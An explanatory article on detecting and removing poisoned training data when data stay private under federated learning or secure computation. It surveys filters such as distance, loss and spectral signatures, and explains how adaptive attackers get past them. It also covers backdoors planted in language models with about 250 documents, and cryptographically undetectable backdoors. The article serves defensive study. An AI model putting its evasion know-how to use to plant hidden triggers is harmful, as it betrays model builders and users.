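# Removing poisoned training data when the data are private: federated learning and secure multi-party computation

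## Private training and the poisoned data it can hide

Data sanitisation is the removal of harmful or anomalous examples from a machine-learning model's training data. An engineer looks for examples that seem wrong, using statistics, a second model or by eye, and deletes them or gives them no weight. Nearly all sanitisation methods require someone to read the data, and two families of techniques deliberately withhold that access. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their data and send out only the results of local training. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute on data that none of them can read. Both allow people to train models on text messages, medical records or bank transactions that nobody would agree to hand over.

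In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) left open whether data sanitisation can work in federated settings without loss of privacy.

### Poisoned examples and honest mistakes

A training example pairs an input with the output that the model should learn to give for it. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a phone keyboard, where the input is the text typed so far and the output is the next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the recorded outputs. Anyone who supplies examples therefore has some influence over the parameters.

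In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, or what someone computes from them, so that the trained model misbehaves. Untargeted attacks lower the model's accuracy across the board. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an untargeted attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker puts many words from ordinary correspondence into messages that the filter will learn from as spam. The filter then scores legitimate mail as spam too. Targeted attacks make the model go wrong on particular inputs that the attacker has picked. For example, a targeted attack could make a speech recogniser misclassify one person's pronunciation of one digit.

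Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen trigger or feature. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The model learns to associate the mark with birds, so the attacker can later add the mark to a picture of any green car to have it misclassified. The trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature, so that the model classifies every green car as a bird without anyone altering the picture. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so a good score on an ordinary test is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

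A poisoned example can look normal. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters an image so slightly that its label still looks correct to a person, but the model's representation of the image moves close to that of the target. A human reviewer with full access to the data could easily approve such an image, and in private training no reviewer has that access.

Most bad data probably don't come from attackers. A user may tap "not relevant" by accident, which creates a wrong label, or a cheap camera may produce low-resolution pictures that software then enlarges. Preprocessing, the code that turns raw records into training examples, can invert the pixels of an image or run words together. Avent and colleagues judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. An engineer would often find a preprocessing bug in a data centre with standard data analysis, but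 in federated learning the code runs on someone else's device, and the server's operator cannot see the bug's effect on the data.

The difference between malice and error matters for sanitisation mainly because an attacker who knows the filter can design examples to pass it, whereas an honest error, such as a fault from a broken preprocessing script, stays the same whatever filter the engineers install.

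### One round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning. Its method, federated averaging, is still the usual starting point. It involves a server and data holders (called clients in the technical literature), which are the people, devices or organisations whose private data go into the training.

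A round begins when the server picks some of the data holders at random and sends them the current parameters, $w_t$. Each chosen data holder $k$ splits its own $n_k$ examples into small batches and, for every batch $b$, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data the data holder has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends it back. The server then takes a weighted average,

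$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that this round's participants hold between them. The next round starts from the result. The difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the data holder's model update, and averaging the models comes to the same thing as adding the weighted average of the updates to $w_t$.

Suppose three data holders have 100, 100 and 200 examples, and local training moves one parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. The weights are a quarter, a quarter and a half, so the shared parameter moves by 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.05 = +0.1. If the third data holder reports −10 instead, the parameter moves by −4.85. Averaging does not guard against this, and the server also relies on each data holder to report its own number of examples, $n_k$. McMahan and colleagues knew that some participants would send corrupted updates, but they put the problem outside the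 scope of their paper.

An attacker can spoil the model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the examples, and the unmodified training software turns them into an update. In model update poisoning, the attacker ignores the examples and sends a made-up update. (In distributed computing, a participant who may send anything at all is called "Byzantine".) Since poisoned data also produce an altered update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. They conjecture that falsifying updates is strictly more powerful but know of no proof. More people may be able to poison data, however, because it doesn't require control of the training software. Even a perfect filter on a data holder's examples can't stop a data holder who never trained on them. Checking updates covers both attacks but doesn't examine individual examples.

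The number of data holders also changes the problem. Cross-device federated learning runs on phones and similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, drawn from a population of at least a million, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given device will probably take part only once, so it has no track record to judge it by. Cross-silo federated learning connects a few known organisations, typically between 2 and 100, which may take part in every round. A hostile hospital in a group of five can do a great deal of damage, whereas a single hostile phone may have an insignificant effect.

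In both settings the data are heterogeneous, meaning their distribution differs between honest data holders, because one person's photographs or messages don't represent everyone's. An unusual update can come from an attacker, a bug, or someone who writes in a minority language.

### Why the updates are private too

Updates are only lists of numbers, but they can reveal private information. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in a keyboard model of a common design, some parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the user typed a particular word. The non-zero entries of one person's update therefore reveal which words that person typed. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) are wrong when they write, in the background section of *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, that updates do not reflect private or personal information, although the same survey lists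 leakage from gradients among the threats.

Gradient inversion goes further and tries to rebuild the examples themselves. The attacker starts from a guess, which may be random noise, computes the update that this guess would have produced, compares it with the update that the data holder really sent, and changes the guess to bring the two closer together. If $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the private input and its label, the attacker looks for

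$$\arg\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

with $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $d$ some measure of distance.

How well private data can be reconstructed from gradients depends a good deal on the kind of data. For text, the method in *DAGER* (2024) recovered whole batches of up to 128 texts almost without error by testing whether candidate sequences of words fit the structure of a language model's gradients. For images, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested modern classifiers and object detectors against a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives. They found reconstruction improbable in performance-optimised configurations, even when the update came from a single image. Their finding does not cover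 two stronger opponents, servers that tamper with the model and attackers who already have a good idea of what the private images look like. *SPEAR++* (2025) states that it is poorly understood when such attacks pose a realistic threat.

This uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that such an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. For organisations under similar supervision, letting a server examine individual updates for poisoning may be no more acceptable than letting it examine the data.

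### Secure aggregation

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the data holders' updates. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server this sum without revealing any individual update. In the version by Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of data holders agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three data holders, A, B and C, have single-number updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on the mask 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 6.

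| Data holder | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 +2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7 +6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −2 −6 | −4 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 12, 4 and −4, which add up to 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the total. Real updates are vectors of perhaps millions of numbers, and the arithmetic is done modulo a fixed number $R$, so values wrap around like hours on a clock. If the masks are drawn uniformly from the whole range, each masked update on its own looks like random noise.

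The simple scheme fails if a phone loses its connection after the phones agree on their masks. If C drops out then, the server is left with 12 + 4 = 16, although A and B's updates sum to 8. The extra 8 is the sum of the masks 2 and 6, which C would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this problem with secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined.

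The number 37, for example, can be split into the shares 81 and 56 modulo 100. The first share is a random number between 0 and 99, and the second is chosen so that the two add up to the secret modulo 100. Here 81 + 56 = 137, which leaves 37 after subtracting 100. Somebody who has only the 81 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a second share that would fit. In a threshold scheme there are $n$ shares, and any $t$ of them are enough to recover the secret, while fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it.

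Data holders therefore distribute shares of their masks in advance, and if one drops out, the others give the server enough shares to rebuild and subtract the missing masks. But a server could then pretend that C had dropped out, collect C's masks and use them to unmask an update that had arrived. To prevent this, each data holder adds a second, private mask, and the others will release shares of either C's pairwise masks or C's private mask, but never both. With further optimizations, the protocol used 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unmasked, for 1,024 users and vectors of about a million 16-bit values. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), rebuilding the masks of absent users remains a major bottleneck as the number of participants grows.

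Even the sum of the participants' updates can leak their training data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is one of the data holders. Every participant receives the shared model before and after a round, so it can work out the average gradient from the difference and subtract its own contribution. The attacker then generates candidate sentences, keeps those whose gradients appear in the remainder, subtracts them, and searches what is left. In the best case, this recovered 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word, from aggregates in which earlier methods had recovered none exactly. The experiment assumes that everyone sends a plain gradient on a shared language model, which favours the attacker. Hiding the individual updates from the server would not have stopped the attack,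 because it uses only the average.

Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to detect. If C sends an update of 4,000 instead of 4, the server obtains a total of 4,008 and may suspect a problem, but it cannot tell who caused it. If C sends 6, the total is 14, which gives the server no reason for suspicion. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes this as a weakness of the whole design, because an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters when the local models are concealed. Bonawitz and colleagues assume in their analysis that all users follow the protocol honestly, and they guard only against the server.

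### What secure computation promises

Secure aggregation is a special case of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only its output. One of the main ways to do this is secret sharing, which splits each secret into shares that are held by different servers. Suppose that the shares of a secret add up to it modulo 100, and that servers S1 and S2 hold the shares 81 and 56 of the secret 37, and the shares 65 and 55 of the secret 20. S1 adds its two shares and gets 46, and S2 gets 11. These add up to 57, which is 37 + 20, and neither server has seen either secret. Multiplications and comparisons are much slower because the servers have to exchange messages, but additions and multiplications are in principle enough to build any computation, including the training of a neural network.

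In the usual arrangement for training, many data holders each split their dataset into shares and send these to a small group of servers, generally two, three or four, assuming that not too many of the servers collude. The servers train on the shares, so no server ever holds a readable example, and even the finished model can remain in shares. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) use this arrangement in *SafeNet* and assume one corrupt server.

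In *Secure Multiparty Computation*, Lindell names privacy and correctness as two central requirements. The parties should learn only their output, and that output should be correct. What a protocol must withstand to meet these requirements depends on how corrupt parties behave. A semi-honest party follows every instruction but studies the messages it receives to try to learn more than it should, while a malicious party may deviate from the instructions in any way. Protocols with malicious security keep their guarantees against malicious parties, up to a certain number of corrupt parties, but are generally less efficient.

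Despite its name, "malicious security" does not cover poisoned data. Cryptographers define it by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one in which every party gives its input to a fully trusted person, who computes the function and returns the result. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more in it than in the imaginary one. If a data holder gives the trusted person poisoned examples, that person correctly trains the model on them and returns a model with a backdoor. The secure protocol produces the same outcome, because it guarantees a correct computation on whatever inputs the parties chose, not that those inputs are true or harmless.

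A data holder can therefore follow every step of the protocol, count as honest in the cryptographic sense, and still ruin the model by supplying poisoned data. Chaudhari and colleagues cite work on a different attack, in which parties deviated from a protocol with only semi-honest security and planted a backdoor in the classifier during the computation. Malicious security, which protects against such deviations, prevents that attack but does not remove poisoned data from the parties' inputs.

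Attackers can easily exploit this gap. Chaudhari and colleagues attacked standard MPC training of logistic regression models and neural networks, with the attacker controlling one of 20 data holders. The backdoor worked every time, and targeted attacks succeeded in more than 83% of cases. Neither was visible in ordinary accuracy figures. These attacks don't violate the standard definition of security, so the researchers widened it to also require that the trained model withstand a number of poisoned data holders.

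MPC also does not limit what can be learned from its output. Even if the protocol runs flawlessly, the trained model may still reveal whether a certain patient was in the training data, because the protocol protects only the computation.

### Three further tools

Differential privacy addresses that last problem. It guarantees, usually by adding noise, that one person's data change the distribution of the output only slightly. In federated learning, the operator typically limits the size of each update, sums the limited updates and adds random noise to the total. These steps also limit the effect of a single poisoned update, but the noise can reduce accuracy, and Avent and colleagues warn that the protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned examples rises.

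A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A data holder might use one to show that every number in a masked update lies within an agreed range, and the server could reject anyone who doesn't. The proof covers only the stated property, so an update well inside the range can still come from poisoned examples.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor designed to run code on data without letting the machine's operator read it. The hardware certifies which program is running, which is called attestation. An ordinary filter could work on readable data inside the enclave, provided that everyone trusts the hardware and its manufacturer. Avent and colleagues also imagine a phone that attests that it computed an update correctly from pictures taken by its own camera. This would exclude invented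 updates, but not updates computed from pictures of a misleading scene.

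## How bad training examples are removed when the data can be read

Suppose an engineer wants to remove bad examples from a collection of e-mails that a company's staff have labelled to train a spam filter. The engineer represents each message as a list of numbers, $x$, such as how often each word occurs in it. (For images, the numbers may be pixel values or the internal activations of a neural network.) A scoring rule then measures how unusual each message is, given its label $y$. The engineer sets a threshold, removes every message that scores above it, and reads a sample of the removed messages. If they are mostly ordinary newsletters, the threshold is too low. If even the lowest-scoring of them are bad examples, more probably remain in the collection. Once the threshold looks right, the engineer trains a new model on the remaining messages, because a model trained before the cleaning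 has already learned from the bad ones.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write out the automatic part of this procedure. From the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$, good and bad examples together, the engineer computes a summary $\beta$, for instance the average of each class. The score $s_\beta(x,y)$ measures how badly an example fits that summary, and the cleaned dataset is

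$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{san}} = \{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D} : s_\beta(x,y) < \tau_y\}$$

where $\tau_y$ is the threshold for class $y$. In their experiments they chose thresholds that removed 5% of each class, however much of it was really bad. They left out the human reader because they were interested in datasets too large for anyone to inspect.

### A filter on a hundred numbers

The summary $\beta$ is computed from data that already contain the poison, so the poison changes it. Suppose each example is a single number, and the clean data are 95 points in roughly a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker adds five poisons at 6. The pooled mean is $(5 \times 6)/100 = 0.3$. The pooled variance is $(95 \times 1 + 5 \times 36)/100 - 0.3^2 = 2.66$, so the standard deviation is 1.63. A common rule removes everything more than three standard deviations from the mean, which here is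 everything above 5.19 or below −4.59. The rule removes all five poisons and almost certainly no clean points.

| Data | Pooled mean | Pooled standard deviation | Upper cut-off | Poisons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 clean, 5 poisons at 6 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 5.19 | 5 of 5 |
| 95 clean, 5 poisons at 1.5 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 3.16 | 0 of 5 |
| 90 clean, 10 poisons at 6 | 0.60 | 2.03 | 6.70 | 0 of 10 |

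Poisons at 1.5 all survive the filter. Lowering the cut-off to just under 1.5 would remove them, but it would also remove about six of the 95 clean points. The filter still helps, because poisons at 1.5 pull the mean by less than 0.08 instead of 0.3. Such a filter limits how much damage each surviving poison can do, so an attacker who wants more influence has to add more poisons.

The rule also misses ten poisons at 6, although it caught five at the same distance from the clean data. The ten inflate the standard deviation so much that the cut-off moves past them. An engineer who knew the mean and standard deviation of clean data would put the cut-off at 3 and catch any number of poisons at 6.

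### Distances, neighbours and losses

The distance-to-centre filter does the same thing with many numbers per example. It computes the centre $\mu_y$ of each class, which is the average of its examples, and scores each example by its distance from it:

$$s(x,y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2$$

This treats all directions alike, although most of them may have nothing to do with the decision that the model has to learn. For two classes, + and −, the slab filter looks only along the line that joins the two centres:

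$$s(x,y) = \left| (\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})^{\top} (x - \mu_y) \right|$$

A spam message with odd formatting may be far from the centre of its class in a harmless direction. The slab filter ignores this distance and removes a message only if it lies unusually far towards the legitimate mail or away from it.

A nearest-neighbour filter scores an example by its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour rather than to a centre. Koh and colleagues used $k = 5$ in their experiments. This suits classes that consist of several separate clumps, where the average may fall in an empty region. But the filter needs access to the whole dataset, since any example may be another's neighbour. The 4,137 training messages of the Enron spam dataset form about 8.6 million pairs, and comparisons are particularly resource-intensive on secret-shared data.

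Loss filters use the model itself. The engineer trains on everything, bad examples included, and scores each example by the loss that this first model has on it:

$$s(x,y) = \ell_{\hat\theta}(x,y), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \ell_\theta(x,y)$$

A legitimate email that someone has marked as spam will usually have a high loss, because the model has learned from thousands of similar emails that were labelled correctly. Rare but correct examples can also have a high loss, because they too conflict with what the model learned from most of the data. Poisoned examples can have a low loss, since the model has trained on them too and may have learned to fit them.

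### Spectral signatures

Backdoors require a different kind of score, because a picture of a plane with one altered pixel and the label "bird" is barely unusual, and a model with the backdoor fits it well. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for traces of such pictures inside the trained network. Training is likely to amplify the altered pixel's signal within the network, because that pixel alone predicts the label. The poisoned pictures should therefore lie further from the clean ones in the network's learned representation than in the raw data.

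Their algorithm begins by training a network on the full dataset. It then takes one class at a time and computes a representation $R(x_i)$ for each of the $n$ examples with that label, using the activations of one of the later layers. Subtracting the class average centres the representations:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i), \qquad M = \big[R(x_i) - \hat R\big]_{i=1}^{n}$$

The next step finds the top right singular vector $v$ of the matrix $M$, which is the direction along which the centred representations spread out most. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

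$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The algorithm removes the $1.5\,\varepsilon$ highest-scoring examples from every class, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and then trains a new network on the rest.

The direction of greatest spread can point at the poison because of how variances combine. Suppose now that $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of a class, and that $\Delta$ is the gap between the average clean and the average poisoned representation. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the clean and the poisoned examples, the covariance of the mixture is

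$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds spread only along the gap. In the example with five poisons at 6, it contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 of the pooled variance of 2.66. When it is large enough compared with the natural spread, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$, and the poisons get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate almost completely if

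$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of either group in any direction. For a poisoned share of 5%, this means a gap of about 11 standard deviations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers made no effort to find the smallest constant that would do.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned images added to one class, most backdoors worked on around 90% of test images or more, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. In many runs, one removal step eliminated every poisoned image. In the worst of the main results, 57 of the 250 remained, but the retrained model still misclassified only 2.0% of the triggered images, against 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. That run also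 had the weakest backdoor, with a success rate of 74.2% before filtering. This fits the explanation, because a network that has learned a trigger less well amplifies it less, leaving a weaker signal for the filter to detect.

The same procedure failed on the raw pixels, where the signal was too weak to detect. It worked on a more varied class, in which the researchers merged cats and dogs into "pets" and planted poisoned cars. After one step, no poisoned cars remained in the class. This is mildly encouraging for settings where honest data differ a lot, though pictures of cats and dogs vary much less than the photographs on a million phones.

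Even a successful run discards many clean images. With an upper bound of 250 poisoned images, the algorithm removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean. Removing all 3,750 did not visibly reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the same bound would remove every example from a class with 375 or fewer.

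### Attackers who know the filter

All these scores assume that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones, either in the data or in the model's representation of them, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) states. An attacker has good reason to violate this assumption. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the spectral filter on image classes with 800 pictures each, 100 of them poisoned. The experimenters specified which class to examine and let the filter flag 135 pictures. For most of the class pairs they tried, it flagged no poisoned pictures, and at best it flagged about half of them. The clean and poisoned pictures were barely separated in the network's representation, so the filter could not find a strong direction that distinguished them.

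Koh and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this kind. They designed attacks on linear classifiers to get past five filters: distance to centre, slab, nearest neighbour, loss, and one that removes points outside the main directions of the data. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter removed 5% of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the classifier's error considerably against all five filters.

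| Dataset | Task | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate mail | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish in a photograph | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | No appreciable change |

On Enron, the spam classifier's error rate rose from about 3% to almost 25%, even though the defender removed more data than the attacker had added. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. When the defender's training differed slightly from what the attacker expected, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage, but the other filters did not. Older attacks, which were designed without any filter in mind, failed against these defences.

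The results for handwritten digits show that filters can work. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had earlier certified that the distance and slab filters together protect this dataset against any attack when the share of poison is low. The two digits are easy to tell apart, and there are many more training images than pixels per image. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more dimensions and their classes overlap more, but leave the question open. Their experiments covered only linear models, so the exact error rates don't carry over to neural networks.

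They conclude that simple data sanitisation fails, and they doubt that a better anomaly detector would solve the problem. Even if a detector had a perfect model of clean data, an attacker could still shift averages with individually plausible points, as the poisons at 1.5 do on a small scale. They think such detectors are well suited to anomalies that arise independently, such as those from natural noise. The filters are therefore probably more useful against broken cameras and mistaken taps than against a determined attacker.

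### Two hundred and fifty documents

Most of these tests assume that the attacker controls a few per cent of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Larger models had seemed safer because even 0.1% of their training text would be an enormous amount to write and place online.

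Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, but not with 100, this backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model how to respond to users, with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language, so the effect isn't necessarily permanent.

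The poisoned documents in the main experiment ended in hundreds of random tokens, and an ordinary text-quality filter might well catch them. The experiment measured how much poison an attacker needs, not how well it can be hidden. But finding so few poisoned documents is a problem for any filter. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest training set holds roughly 155 million documents. A filter that flags one in a thousand would leave reviewers with about 155,000 documents to check, at most 250 of them poisoned.

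The mathematical guarantee for spectral signatures also becomes useless at this scale. The gap it requires grows as the share of poison shrinks, from 11 standard deviations at 5% to roughly 1,900 at 0.00016%. The algorithm also can't run on web text unmodified, because it processes examples one labelled class at a time and web text has no class labels.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code trained on smaller, labelled datasets. Every attack configuration tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The poisoned models also did well enough on ordinary measures that a developer might choose them over clean ones. These figures don't measure how well a filter stops the attacks. However, the paper aims to improve the spectral filter of 2018, so researchers were still tuning that defence seven years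 later.

### Backdoors that leave no trace in the data

A perfect data filter would still miss a backdoor that didn't come from the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor that lets it change any decision by altering a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model on past cases and finds nothing wrong.

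The researchers prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in a strict sense. One of their constructions applies to any classifier, and a detector that can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. Another construction, for a specific, fairly simple type of model that passes its inputs through randomly chosen features, withstands a detector that can read every parameter and all the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Telling the two models apart would then require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

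Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that someone who only supplies bad data can plant an undetectable backdoor. They take the spectral filter's success as a sign that backdoors planted by poisoning can probably be detected. Their result matters here because someone has to run the computation in private training too. One remedy they mention is to have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the random numbers jointly, a task well suited to secure computation.

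*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines how far the impossibility extends to poisoning. A backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs trigger it. Kaneko argues that if the model learns this rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with a similar sample can learn it too by running the same training procedure. An attacker therefore can't install a rule that is easy for the model to learn but hard for everybody else. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the rules that the attacker could install. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither attacker nor defender did better than chance.

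This somewhat weakens the 2022 result, but it helps a filter less than it may seem to. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggering and harmless inputs as the attacker used. Kaneko expects the triggering examples to come from analysis of past incidents or from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. He grants that representative examples are hard to get when the attacker makes the triggers rare or obscure. For one family of rules, labels from an existing method that searches a model for its trigger also sufficed, as long as the rules were only moderately complex. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from finding the poisoned examples in a training set. The proof doesn't cover attackers who optimise the inputs themselves, as in many clean-label attacks.

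### What the procedure needs

Every score above is a function of an individual $x$ and $y$, so a person or program must be able to read each example. A loss or spectral score also needs a model that has already trained on the suspect data. In federated learning, only the data holder can read the examples. Scoring the model updates instead means judging a whole collection of examples by one list of numbers.

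The score also needs a reference for what is normal. The filters above mostly take theirs from the dataset itself, which poison can distort, as the ten points at 6 did. A small set of examples that people have checked by hand is more reliable. Koh and colleagues describe a method called Reject on Negative Impact, which trains one model on the trusted set and another on the trusted set plus a single new example, and rejects the example if the two models differ significantly. They consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting good data that do not resemble it. That risk is greater with private data, because whoever assembles the trusted set has never seen the data holders' examples. Avent and colleagues warn that a long tail of unusual but honest users may look like noise.

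A person has to look at what the filter removed and adjust the threshold. The 5% in the distance filter and the bound $\varepsilon$ in the spectral one are guesses, and the removed examples are the best evidence of whether they are right. The 3,500 clean images that the spectral filter discards might be a random selection, or they might include nearly every picture of some rare bird. An engineer who is allowed to see the images can find out in a few minutes.

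Finally, someone must be able to remove the examples and train again. In a data centre, this takes computing time. In federated learning, the server can refuse a data holder's update, but it can't delete one photograph from a phone, and the phone may never take part in training again. Avent and colleagues say a typical cross-device training run takes one to ten days, so repeating it for each new threshold would be slow even if the same phones came back.

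Avent and colleagues concluded in 2019 that data sanitisation does not work directly in federated settings, because it generally requires access to the data holders' data or to similar data. They left open whether engineers can adapt the existing methods without loss of privacy or whether poisoning in federated learning requires new defences. They also cited experiments by Koh and colleagues as a reason to think that even a federated version of sanitisation may not be enough, since an attacker can adapt to it.

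## Having data holders clean their own data

The server is not allowed to read the training data, but each data holder can read its own, so the simplest answer is to have data holders do the filtering. The server sends them a scoring rule and a threshold, or a small filter model, along with the current parameters. Each data holder scores its examples, sets aside those that fail, trains on the rest and returns its update as usual. It may also report how many examples it removed, and secure aggregation can add up these counts so that the server sees only the total. In the strictest version, data holders report nothing to the server about the filtering.

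When data holders clean their own data, the filter can read each example and the data holder can leave out a single photograph, both of which are also easy in a data centre. But a data holder with few examples has a poor idea of what normal data look like, and the engineers never see what the filter removed. If the total shows that 2% of all examples failed, the engineers can't tell whether those were blurred pictures from broken cameras or correct messages in a minority language.

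### Ten points instead of a hundred

Suppose ten data holders each have ten of the 100 points from the earlier example (95 clean points around 0 and five poisons at 6), and one of them has all five poisons and five clean points. Its mean is (5 × 6)/10 = 3, its variance is (5 × 1 + 5 × 36)/10 − 3² = 9.5, and its standard deviation is about 3.1. Three standard deviations above the mean is now 12.2, so the rule that removed all five poisons from the pooled data removes nothing here. This can happen even when every data holder is honest, since the one with the poisons may just have a faulty sensor.

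The data holders can fix this by sharing three totals. Each reports its number of points, their sum and the sum of their squares, and secure aggregation shows the server only the combined totals, which are 100, 30 and 275. The pooled mean is 0.3 and the pooled variance is 275/100 − 0.3² = 2.66, as before. The server sends back the cut-off of 5.19, and the data holder with the five poisoned points deletes them all.

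A shared standard can also remove correct data. If the five points at 6 were correct readings from an unusual group of patients, the pooled rule would still delete them, whereas the local rule would keep them.

### A jointly trained filter for wrong labels

In *FedDiv*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) share a filter in much the same way, but learn it during training. The filter is used to find wrong labels, and it scores each example by its loss.

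In each round, the server sends the current model and the current filter to some of the data holders. Each one uses the filter to divide its examples into clean and suspect ones, and trains. It then computes the loss of every example under its newly trained model and fits two bell curves to these losses, a lower one for correct labels and a higher one for wrong labels. Each curve $g$ has a mean $\mu_g$, a variance $\sigma_g^2$ and a weight $\pi_g$, the share of examples that belong to it. The data holder sends these six numbers to the server, which averages them across data holders, weighted by their numbers of examples. The averaged curves are the filter for the next round. An example with loss $\ell$ passes as clean if

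$$\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)} \ge 0.5$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $\ell$ and curve 1 is the lower one.

Sharing helps a data holder most when none of its labels are wrong. If the holder fits two curves to its own losses alone, they will still split the losses into a lower and a higher group, and the holder will throw out correct examples that are merely difficult.

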